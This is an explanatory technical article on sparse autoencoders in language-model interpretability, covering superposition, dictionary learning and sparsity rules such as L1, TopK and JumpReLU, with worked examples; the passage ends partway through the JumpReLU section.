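# Sparse autoencoders: how model activations are factorised into latents, and what the word "latent" means

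## What are a model's activations, and why are they hard to read?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text, and everything it writes next depends on them. The autoencoder rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers call the units in this description latents, and they or another language model give each one a short label, such as "Arabic script".

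Sparse autoencoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The technique builds on much older work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Two papers applied it to language models in 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Both address the same problem, that the numbers inside a model make little sense individually.

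### From text to activation vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. Tokens are smaller in less common scripts. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, the Arabic letter ث takes up two tokens.

Most current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of them that interpretability researchers generally use. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of d numbers. Then comes a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list already there, and this running total is the residual stream. After layer ℓ the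 list for one token is therefore

h_ℓ = h₀ + (the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ)

where h₀ is the embedding. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

The word "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about mortgages as in one about rivers. A few layers later, its activations in the two sentences differ because attention has brought in information from the words around it.

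An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in one of the two small Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, and 1,024 in the other; in large models it can have tens of thousands. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, d numbers fix a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. Each coordinate of that space is a neuron. The MLP also has activations between its input and output, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and researchers train sparse autoencoders on those too.

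### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious way to read an activation vector is to find out what makes each neuron's activation go up, but this works only for some neurons. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has neurons that respond to curves and apparently to nothing else, but it also has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

Bricken and colleagues found the same thing in a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, which is about the smallest transformer that has an MLP. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. If this neuron takes a high value on a token, an observer learns only that the text is probably one of these four unrelated things, and has to check other neurons to find out which. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Barez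 and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a neuron counts as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it change the model's behaviour for both.

A single concept can also be spread across many neurons. The one-layer model has a fairly clean representation of Arabic script, but nobody would find it by examining neurons individually. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among the twenty inputs that activate them most, and found only one neuron, with one such input. They used a sparse autoencoder to recover the pattern that does track Arabic script. In that pattern, 27 neurons have weights of magnitude at least 0.1, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the pattern responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

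There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. Every part of the transformer connects to the stream through a matrix. Elhage and colleagues observed that if the whole space is rotated and those matrices are rotated to match, the model produces exactly the same outputs from entirely different coordinates. There is more reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be meaningful, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, and uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis. In practice, though, some residual-stream coordinates do stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from this finding and provisionally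 traces it to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

Researchers disagree about how poor neurons are as units, at least for MLPs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covers 13 transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. In late layers, nearly half of the active transcoder units each tracked a single MLP neuron.

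*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained a language model whose MLP units are interpretable by design, then distilled that MLP into an ordinary dense one. Because they knew the original units, they could count how many were mixed into each dense neuron, and found about 150. A distilled layer may differ from one trained in the ordinary way, so it is hard to generalise this figure to other models. Taken together, the results suggest that many MLP neurons are usable units of analysis, that many others are not, and that one cannot tell in advance which are which. They do little to support using neurons as units in the residual stream, where the case for doing so was already weakest.

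### Features as directions

A pattern spread over 27 neurons can track Arabic script even when no single neuron does. This suggests describing an activation vector in terms of directions instead of individual neurons. A direction in activation space is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron, usually scaled to have length one. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding up the products. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others.

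A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", or the model's representation of that property (authors also use the word in other ways). The idea that models represent features as directions goes back to word embeddings, where researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". If several features are present at once, their directions add up:

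x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the activation vector, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls this linear representation and distinguishes it from linear accessibility, which requires each feature to have a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x is at least approximately zᵢ. Linear accessibility matters to the model itself because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can recover a linearly accessible feature in a single step.

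The assumption has decent support but is unproven. Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as a geometric structure in activation space, because models seem to encode some concepts on low-dimensional surfaces that no single direction captures. They also warn that a successful intervention may not show every way a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

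### Superposition

A d-dimensional space can fit only d directions that are all at right angles to each other. Language presumably involves many more properties worth tracking than 512, or even ten thousand. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with d.

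The dot product of x with the probe for feature i is zᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that probe. These unwanted contributions are called interference. Inactive features contribute nothing, so features that are rarely active can share dimensions with little interference.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network, using synthetic data with five features of unequal importance. The network compressed each five-number input into two numbers, then reconstructed the five using the same weights in reverse, an added constant for each feature and a ReLU. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,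 it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never kept more than two features, however rare they were.

The pentagon's corners, numbered 1 to 5 in order, represent five feature directions, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot product is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour, and −0.81 along the two far corners. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative constant added before it removes the 0.31. If features 1 and 3 are active together, each with strength 1, their sum points exactly along direction 2 and has length 0.62. This is the same vector that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62. When each feature is inactive 90% of the time, two or more of the five coincide on only about 8% of inputs, so this ambiguity is rare enough for the arrangement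 to work. If each feature were active half the time, they would coincide on 81% of inputs, and the arrangement would be useless.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions, d, are needed to represent m features when at most k are active at once. If the overlap between any two features' directions is smaller than ε/k, the active features can shift any one reading by at most ε. Such directions exist once d is of the order of k² log m. With k held fixed, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with d, while doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions required. They also proved that no other arrangement does much better if the features are read linearly. Nonlinear recovery needs far fewer dimensions, of the order of k log(m/k). These theorems show that superposition is possible, but whether training produces it is an empirical question.

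The evidence on that point is thinner. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a small set of features with human ratings, related features had aligned directions. This suggests that some overlap encodes a relation between features rather than being a side effect of crowding.

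Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although no directions overlap. Anthropic had hoped to build models without superposition and read their neurons directly. This result was a large part of why the group gave up on that and began decomposing the activations of ordinary models.

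### Autoencoders

The tool for that decomposition is a variant of the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The encoder turns the input into a new list of numbers, called the hidden layer. The decoder turns the hidden layer back into a list of the original length, called the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights of both to shrink the difference between the reconstruction and the input. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains these parts with illustrations.

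An autoencoder is useful because its hidden layer is restricted in some way. Without a restriction, a wide enough hidden layer could simply copy the input, which is pointless in itself. The classic restriction is to make the hidden layer narrow, so that the network has to compress the input. The toy network with the pentagon is an autoencoder of this kind, with five inputs, two hidden units and five outputs.

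A sparse autoencoder usually has a hidden layer wider than its input and is trained to keep most hidden units at zero on any given input. The decoder must then rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, each multiplied by the value of its hidden unit.

Nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the autoencoder has to learn them from the activations. Even when the directions are known, a vector can be ambiguous. In the pentagon example, one active feature and two active features gave the same point. Sparsity resolves such cases by favouring the description with fewer active features, which is likely to be right only if features are rarely active. Researchers make this assumption and train the autoencoder to identify which directions are present in each activation vector, and how strongly.

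## How does a sparse autoencoder factorise activations?

A sparse autoencoder with m latents approximates an activation vector x by a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, scaled to length one (d without a subscript is still the number of dimensions). The latent activation zᵢ is a number, zero or positive, that sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. The bias b is a vector of d numbers added to every sum. After training, the directions and the bias stay fixed, and only the latent activations, most of which are zero on any given token, vary between tokens.

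The equation looks like the earlier one for features, but the directions aᵢ in that equation belonged to the language model, whereas the autoencoder learns the directions dᵢ. Cunningham and colleagues use separate letters for the two, and aim for a dictionary in which every true direction has a close match. The equation can hold even if the dictionary falls short of this goal, because an autoencoder can also rebuild x accurately from directions the language model does not use.

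### The matrix form

Researchers train the autoencoder on vectors from a great many tokens. Stacking N of these vectors as the rows of a matrix X turns N equations into one:

X ≈ ZD + 1bᵀ

The 1 stands for a column of N ones, so the last term adds b to every row. The table gives the shapes, using the sizes from the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely.

| Symbol | Shape | Contents | Size in that autoencoder |
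|---|---|---|---|
| X | N by d | one activation vector per row | 8 billion by 512 |
| Z | N by m | one sparse code per row | 8 billion by 4,096 |
| D | m by d | one dictionary direction per row | 4,096 by 512 |
| b | 1 by d (as bᵀ) | the bias | 1 by 512 |

Factorising a matrix means finding two matrices whose product equals or approximates it. Bricken and colleagues describe this decomposition as "a linear matrix factorization of the kind commonly employed in dictionary learning". Dictionary learning means finding both factors at once when one of them, Z, must be sparse. The step from Z back to X is linear, so doubling a latent activation doubles its contribution to X, but the step from X to Z is not linear.

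Some papers transpose the matrices, which doesn't change the factorisation. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts each activation vector in a column, which makes X d by N and reverses the order of the product.

In this example, X has about 4 trillion entries and Z has about 33 trillion. Z is a simpler description only because nearly all its entries are zero.

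The factorisation also ignores what the language model later does with x, so training favours a direction only if it helps to rebuild activations. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a direction's effect on the model's output remains available as an independent check. The factorisation ignores token order too, so shuffling the rows of X would change nothing. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) consider this a defect. They found that the vectors for the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder treats each vector as independent of its neighbours.

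### Encoder and decoder

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = Dᵀz + b

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix Wₑ is m by d, and the encoder bias bₑ has m numbers, one per latent. The decoder matrix Dᵀ is the dictionary on its side, d by m, with one direction in each column.

The encoder subtracts b from x. It then takes the dot product of the result with each row of Wₑ, adds that latent's own bias, and applies the ReLU. A negative bias works as a threshold, as in the pentagon network. The decoder forms the weighted sum and adds b back. Training starts b at the geometric median of the data, a kind of centre, so the latents mostly describe how a vector differs from a typical one.

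Each latent therefore has two vectors of its own, an encoder row that detects a pattern and a decoder direction that writes it. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be equal, which researchers call tying the weights. They expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be much the same, and tying also halves the memory required. In their experiments, tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations.

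Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, let the encoder and decoder weights differ. In their trained autoencoders, latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart. For example, three latents responded to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The wider angles between their encoder rows made each latent respond less to the others' text. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and decoder direction, which is their dot product after scaling both to length one. The median was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. This is decent evidence that detecting a pattern and writing it are different tasks, at least in MLP layers.

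The dictionary directions have length one so that an autoencoder trained with a penalty on large latent activations can't reduce the penalty just by lengthening its directions. Halving a latent activation and doubling the length of its direction would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, but the activations would be no sparser.

### Sparsity in place of fewer dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise high-dimensional data, gives a factorisation of the same form. It finds the K perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, so Z is N by K and D is K by d. PCA compresses the data because K is smaller than d, so each vector is described by K numbers instead of d. Those numbers are generally all non-zero, and every vector uses the same K directions.

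PCA cannot undo superposition. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), point out that methods like PCA find at most d directions. Even within that limit, PCA can miss feature directions. Suppose that the five features of the pentagon occur equally often, equally strongly and one at a time. A graph of the data would then show five rays from the centre. But the variance is the same along every line through the centre, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes.

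A sparse autoencoder can have far more directions than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for 512 neurons, or 256 times as many. Only a small number of latents are active for each token. If 20 are active, the reconstruction uses only 20 directions, as PCA with K = 20 would, but the autoencoder can use a different 20 for the next token.

Without sparsity, the extra width would be useless. With 2d latents, an autoencoder can rebuild every possible vector perfectly by copying it. For each coordinate of x, one latent takes the coordinate's value when it is positive, and its direction points up that axis. A second latent takes the size of the value when it is negative, and its direction points down the same axis. In two dimensions, the vector (3, −2) gets the code (3, 0, 0, 2), and the decoder computes

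3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, −1) = (3, −2)

The reconstruction error is zero, but the factorisation provides no new information, because the latents are just the neurons, each split in two. Any other set of perpendicular axes would work equally well, so there are infinitely many such solutions. Real autoencoders are large enough to represent them. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with exactly 2d directions in their main comparison of interpretability.

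Copying typically needs d active latents per vector, so a rule that allows only a few, or penalises each one, prevents it. Cunningham and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity by editing activations in Pythia-410M to move its prediction for one sentence towards its prediction for a version with a different name. Editing a few latents of a sparse dictionary moved the prediction closer to the target than editing the same number of PCA components. This advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without a sparsity penalty, which suggests that the benefit came from sparsity and not from the autoencoder format.

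Trained autoencoders often learn something like the copying solution. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) cite an earlier finding that dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near-opposite. Latent activations cannot be negative, so representing both directions along a line takes two latents. Nelson and colleagues estimate that this halves what a dictionary of a given size can represent.

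### Three directions in a plane

A small case shows what the encoder gets right and wrong. Take d = 2 and m = 3, with unit directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three decoder directions is −0.5, and the three add up to zero. The encoder uses the same directions, with a ReLU and no biases.

If x = 2d₁, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds x exactly.

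If x = d₁ + d₂, its dot product is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with d₁, 0.5 with d₂, and −1 with d₃. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns a vector that points in the same direction as x but is half as long. The code (1, 1, 0) would have reconstructed x exactly, so the encoder has activated the right latents but given them the wrong values.

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, write out where such errors come from. When the encoder and decoder share their weights, the encoder's dot products equal

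z + (DDᵀ − I)z

where z is the true code, DDᵀ is the table of dot products between all pairs of directions, and I is the table that would result if the directions were all perpendicular. The second term is the interference from the previous section. For the code (1, 1, 0) it is (−0.5, −0.5, −1), which gives the values 0.5, 0.5 and −1 found above. With a perpendicular dictionary it would vanish.

The code (1, 1, 0) is not the only exact one:

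| Code for x = d₁ + d₂ | Reconstruction | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | half the correct length | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | exact | 2 |
| (2, 2, 1) | exact | 3 |
| (0, 0, −1) | exact | 1 |

Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three latent activations doesn't change the reconstruction. Every code of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) is therefore exact, and t = 0, 1 and −1 give the three exact rows of the table.

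The vector might contain two features at strength 1, three features at strengths 2, 2 and 1, or the opposite of whatever d₃ represents, and the vector alone does not determine which. The ReLU excludes the last reading by preventing negative values, and a preference for fewer active latents then selects (1, 1, 0). If negative values were allowed, the same preference would select −1 on d₃. Adding a fourth direction opposite to d₃ would also let a single latent account for the whole vector. The code therefore depends on the dictionary and the constraints on the latents as well as on the activations. For some dictionaries the sparsest code is unique, but this example shows that uniqueness is not automatic.

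Untying the weights can fix the case that went wrong, but it makes another case go wrong. Suppose the encoder row for latent 1 has dot product 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, so the latent correctly takes the value 1 on d₁ + d₂. Since the three directions add up to zero, the row's dot products with them must also add up to zero, so its dot product with d₃ is −1. The latent is then 0 on d₁ + d₃, when it should be 1. Getting both cases right would require dot products of 1, 0 and 0, which don't add up to zero. A bias does not help, because the latent must also take the value 1 on d₁ and 2 on 2d₁, which forces the bias to be zero.

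Overlaps this large are unusual in hundreds of dimensions, but there are also many more latents that can interfere with each other, so interference is reduced rather than eliminated.

### One pass or many steps

Classical sparse coding uses a given dictionary and no encoder. For each x, it runs a separate search for the code with at most k non-zero entries that best rebuilds x. Finding the best code is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. With 4,096 directions, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 of them. Practical methods therefore find approximate solutions.

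Basis pursuit minimises the sum of the absolute values in the code instead of the number of non-zero entries, which makes the search a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Matching pursuit builds up the code one direction at a time. It chooses the direction whose dot product with the vector is largest in magnitude, subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it, and repeats with what is left, as Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. On d₁ + d₂, matching pursuit chooses d₃ with a coefficient of −1 and stops because nothing is left.

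Both methods need an existing dictionary. K-SVD is one of several algorithms that learn one. In each round, it computes sparse codes for all the data with the current dictionary, then updates the dictionary's directions one by one to fit the data better. This means solving the coding problem again for every vector in every round.

Lubana and colleagues write the training of a sparse autoencoder as the ordinary sparse coding problem with the added constraint that each code must equal the encoder's output for that vector. In the example from Bricken and colleagues, this constraint replaces 33 trillion free entries of Z with the encoder's 2.1 million weights and biases. After training, coding a new vector takes one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation for the search is done during training and every later use takes little computation.

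A sparse autoencoder's encoder loses some precision because it performs only the first step of an iterative algorithm that Makhzani and Frey discuss. The algorithm first takes the k largest dot products to decide which directions are active, then solves for the values that fit best using only those directions, and repeats both steps until the result stops changing. For d₁ + d₂ with k = 2, the first step picks directions 1 and 2, with dot products of 0.5 each, and the second corrects the values to 1 and 1. Training can adjust the encoder's weights to improve the values on average, but the encoder cannot correct them for an individual vector.

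Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it could scale to the billions of vectors they wanted to train on. They also worried that the iterative methods might be too powerful, and recover features from the activations that the language model cannot access. An encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at reading the model's activations. Garg and colleagues proved a gap between linear and nonlinear recovery, which partly supports this worry about iterative methods. But the argument only supports using an encoder of about the right power, and gives no reason to think that the encoder makes the same mistakes as the model.

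Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, regard the simple encoder as a weakness. They cite earlier work in which a network needed a specialised recurrent design, with repeated steps, to learn good sparse codes, even when the dictionary was known and the correct codes were available to train on.

Leask and colleagues went back to using matching pursuit instead of an encoder, and their results show that the computation it requires no longer rules it out. They built the dictionary from actual activation vectors, adding a vector whenever the existing dictionary reconstructed it too poorly. This took about 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder, and they applied it to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To measure quality, they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and checked how much worse its predictions became. The results were similar to or slightly worse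 than those of sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2. Because the dictionary and the encoder were changed together, the comparison cannot show which was responsible, but it suggests that a stronger search at coding time is not enough to make up for a less carefully learned dictionary.

### Where the method comes from

Sparse coding entered this line of work through the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small edges at particular angles. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of "basis functions", which correspond to dictionary directions, and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. One of the three penalties they tried was the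 absolute value, which Cunningham and Bricken and their colleagues later used.

Their iterative method searched for the best coefficients for each patch and adjusted the basis functions after every 100 patches. They ran it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 basis functions had become small oriented patterns much like those the cells respond to. PCA components, by contrast, extended across the whole patch. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined the case that matters for superposition, where the dictionary has more elements than the input effectively has dimensions.

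Makhzani and Frey removed the inner search by using an autoencoder with tied weights that keeps only the k largest hidden units for each input. Training and coding then require only matrix multiplication and sorting. They wanted better features for classifying images of handwritten digits and toys, and were not trying to explain another network.

Other researchers were meanwhile applying sparse coding to representations of language. Bricken and colleagues list several studies of word embeddings, one of which already used a sparse autoencoder. They also list a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. The dictionary in that study had fewer directions than the residual stream had dimensions, so it could not have separated more features than there were dimensions.

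In a 2022 Conjecture report, Sharkey and colleagues generated artificial activations in superposition, using twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. They then trained a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on these activations. To their slight surprise, its decoder directions closely matched the known ones, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. The data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the experiment shows that an autoencoder can find a sparse factorisation where one exists, but not that one exists in language models. The results from the MLP layers of a small transformer looked different enough that the researchers called for further experiments.

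Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, extended this work to the Pythia models. The group at Anthropic was working on the same idea in parallel, and credits Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on sparse autoencoders while it was still exploring them as one of several options.

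## How is the dictionary trained, and what does the sparsity rule change?

A sparse autoencoder starts with a random dictionary. Each training step adjusts the weights so that the autoencoder rebuilds a batch of activation vectors slightly better while keeping their codes sparse. Training often takes more than a million steps. Several rules can keep the codes sparse, and the choice of rule affects how many latents are active on a token, how accurate their values are, and sometimes what the latents respond to.

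### One training step

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the procedure in detail. They trained a large collection of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. For each autoencoder, it went roughly as follows:

1. Run the language model on billions of tokens of text and save its activation vectors at one layer. The language model is frozen, so its own weights never change.
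2. Shuffle the vectors, and multiply them all by one constant so that their average squared length is 1.
3. Take a batch of 4,096 vectors. The encoder computes a sparse code for each one, and the decoder turns each code into a reconstruction.
4. Compute the loss, a number that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for codes that are not sparse.
5. Work out how the loss would change with each weight, and use Adam to move the encoder matrix, the decoder matrix and the biases a little in the direction that lowers it.
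6. Rescale every dictionary direction to length one, then return to step 3 with the next batch.

Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens come from the same document, and a batch of similar vectors would pull the weights towards that document. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within groups of about a million vectors. They suspected that a more thorough shuffle would not help much, but did not test this.

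Most of the practical difficulty is in handling the data. Eight billion activation vectors from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model take up about 100 tebibytes. Each training step takes only 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training on all eight billion vectors takes about two million steps, or roughly a day at that speed.

Because the reconstruction error is squared, a few extremely long vectors can also dominate the loss and distort training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, describes filtering them out. In two of the Qwen models, these vectors occur most often on the first token of a text.

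The rescaling in step 6 prevents the problem described in the previous section, where an autoencoder lowers its penalty just by lengthening its directions. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative from Anthropic that multiplies each activation by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty. Lengthening a direction then doesn't lower the penalty, so the directions can have any length.

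### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Bricken and Cunningham and their colleagues trained their autoencoders with the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ makes the codes sparser, but they keep less information about x, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers therefore usually train several autoencoders with different values of λ and compare them.

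Penalising the number of active latents, known as L0, would be more natural. But lowering an activation from 2 to 1.9 leaves L0 unchanged, so L0 gives ordinary gradient-based training no direction in which to adjust the weights. The L1 penalty falls steadily as an activation falls, and it is often lower for codes with fewer active latents. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the exact codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) have L1 penalties of 2λ and 5λ respectively.

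The drawback is that the L1 penalty also lowers activations that ought to stay high. Suppose x consists of a single dictionary direction at strength a, and the latent for that direction takes the value z. The loss is then

(a − z)² + λz

Its derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

If the true strength is 2 and λ is 0.4, the best value for the latent is 1.8. This reduction, called shrinkage, adds 0.04 to the squared error but takes 0.08 off the penalty.

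In this simple case, every active latent loses 0.2. A strength of 10 shrinks by only 2%, but a strength of 0.5 shrinks by 40%, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. Removing very weak activations makes the code sparse, which is useful, but shrinking the remaining activations distorts their strengths.

The L1 penalty does not shrink all activations by the same proportion, so multiplying them by a constant afterwards does not restore the right values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) also presents evidence that the penalty leads to worse encoder and decoder directions, which no rescaling of the activations can fix.

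They designed the Gated SAE to deal with shrinkage. An ordinary encoder uses one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to set its value. The L1 penalty is needed for the decision but biases the value. A gated encoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate gᵢ and a magnitude vᵢ, and combines them:

zᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The L1 penalty applies only to the gates. The gate and the magnitude share an encoder row to save parameters, but their biases and scales differ.

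An on/off gate has no useful gradient, so reconstruction error alone cannot train the gate. The researchers added a loss term that measures how well the positive gate values reconstruct the input when passed through a frozen copy of the decoder. This increases the compute needed for each training step by about 50%. In tests on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs largely removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for a similar reconstruction. To make the training compute comparable, the researchers gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents.

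### TopK and BatchTopK

Another way to avoid shrinkage is to drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at OpenAI by applying Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse rule to language models. Let uᵢ be the pre-activation of latent i, meaning the number the encoder computes for it before any sparsity rule. The TopK rule is

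zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is one of the k largest pre-activations for this token, and 0 otherwise

The main loss is just the squared reconstruction error. L0 is fixed at k, so there is no λ to tune, and researchers can easily compare two autoencoders at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than the L1 version at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the number of latents.

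TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens presumably carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) addresses this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of B tokens, the rule is

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is one of the Bk largest pre-activations in the batch, and 0 otherwise

The average is still k active latents per token, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, with pre-activations (0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 2.0) and (0.1, 0.4, 1.5, 0.2). The batch keeps its four largest values, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, so three latents are active on the first token and one on the second. Letting the number vary improved reconstruction at the same average sparsity. The researchers did not test whether people could interpret the latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as those of TopK.

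Under this rule, a token's code depends on which other tokens are in its batch. That is tolerable in training but awkward afterwards, when a researcher wants one fixed code for each activation vector. Barez and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to replace the batch rule after training with a single threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates this threshold from the values that passed the cut during training. In the two-token example, any threshold from 0.4 up to just under 0.9 would give the same codes as the batch rule.

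### JumpReLU

JumpReLU also uses thresholds, but each latent has its own and learns it during training:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here θᵢ is the threshold of latent i. Values above it pass through unchanged. The table shows the result of each rule on the pre-activations (0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 2.0).

| Rule | Sparse code | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 2.0) | 4 |
| ReLU, with every encoder bias lowered by 0.8 | (0, 0.4, 0.1, 1.2) | 3 |
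| TopK with k = 2 | (0, 1.2, 0, 2.0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.8 | (0, 1.2, 0.9, 2.0) | 3 |

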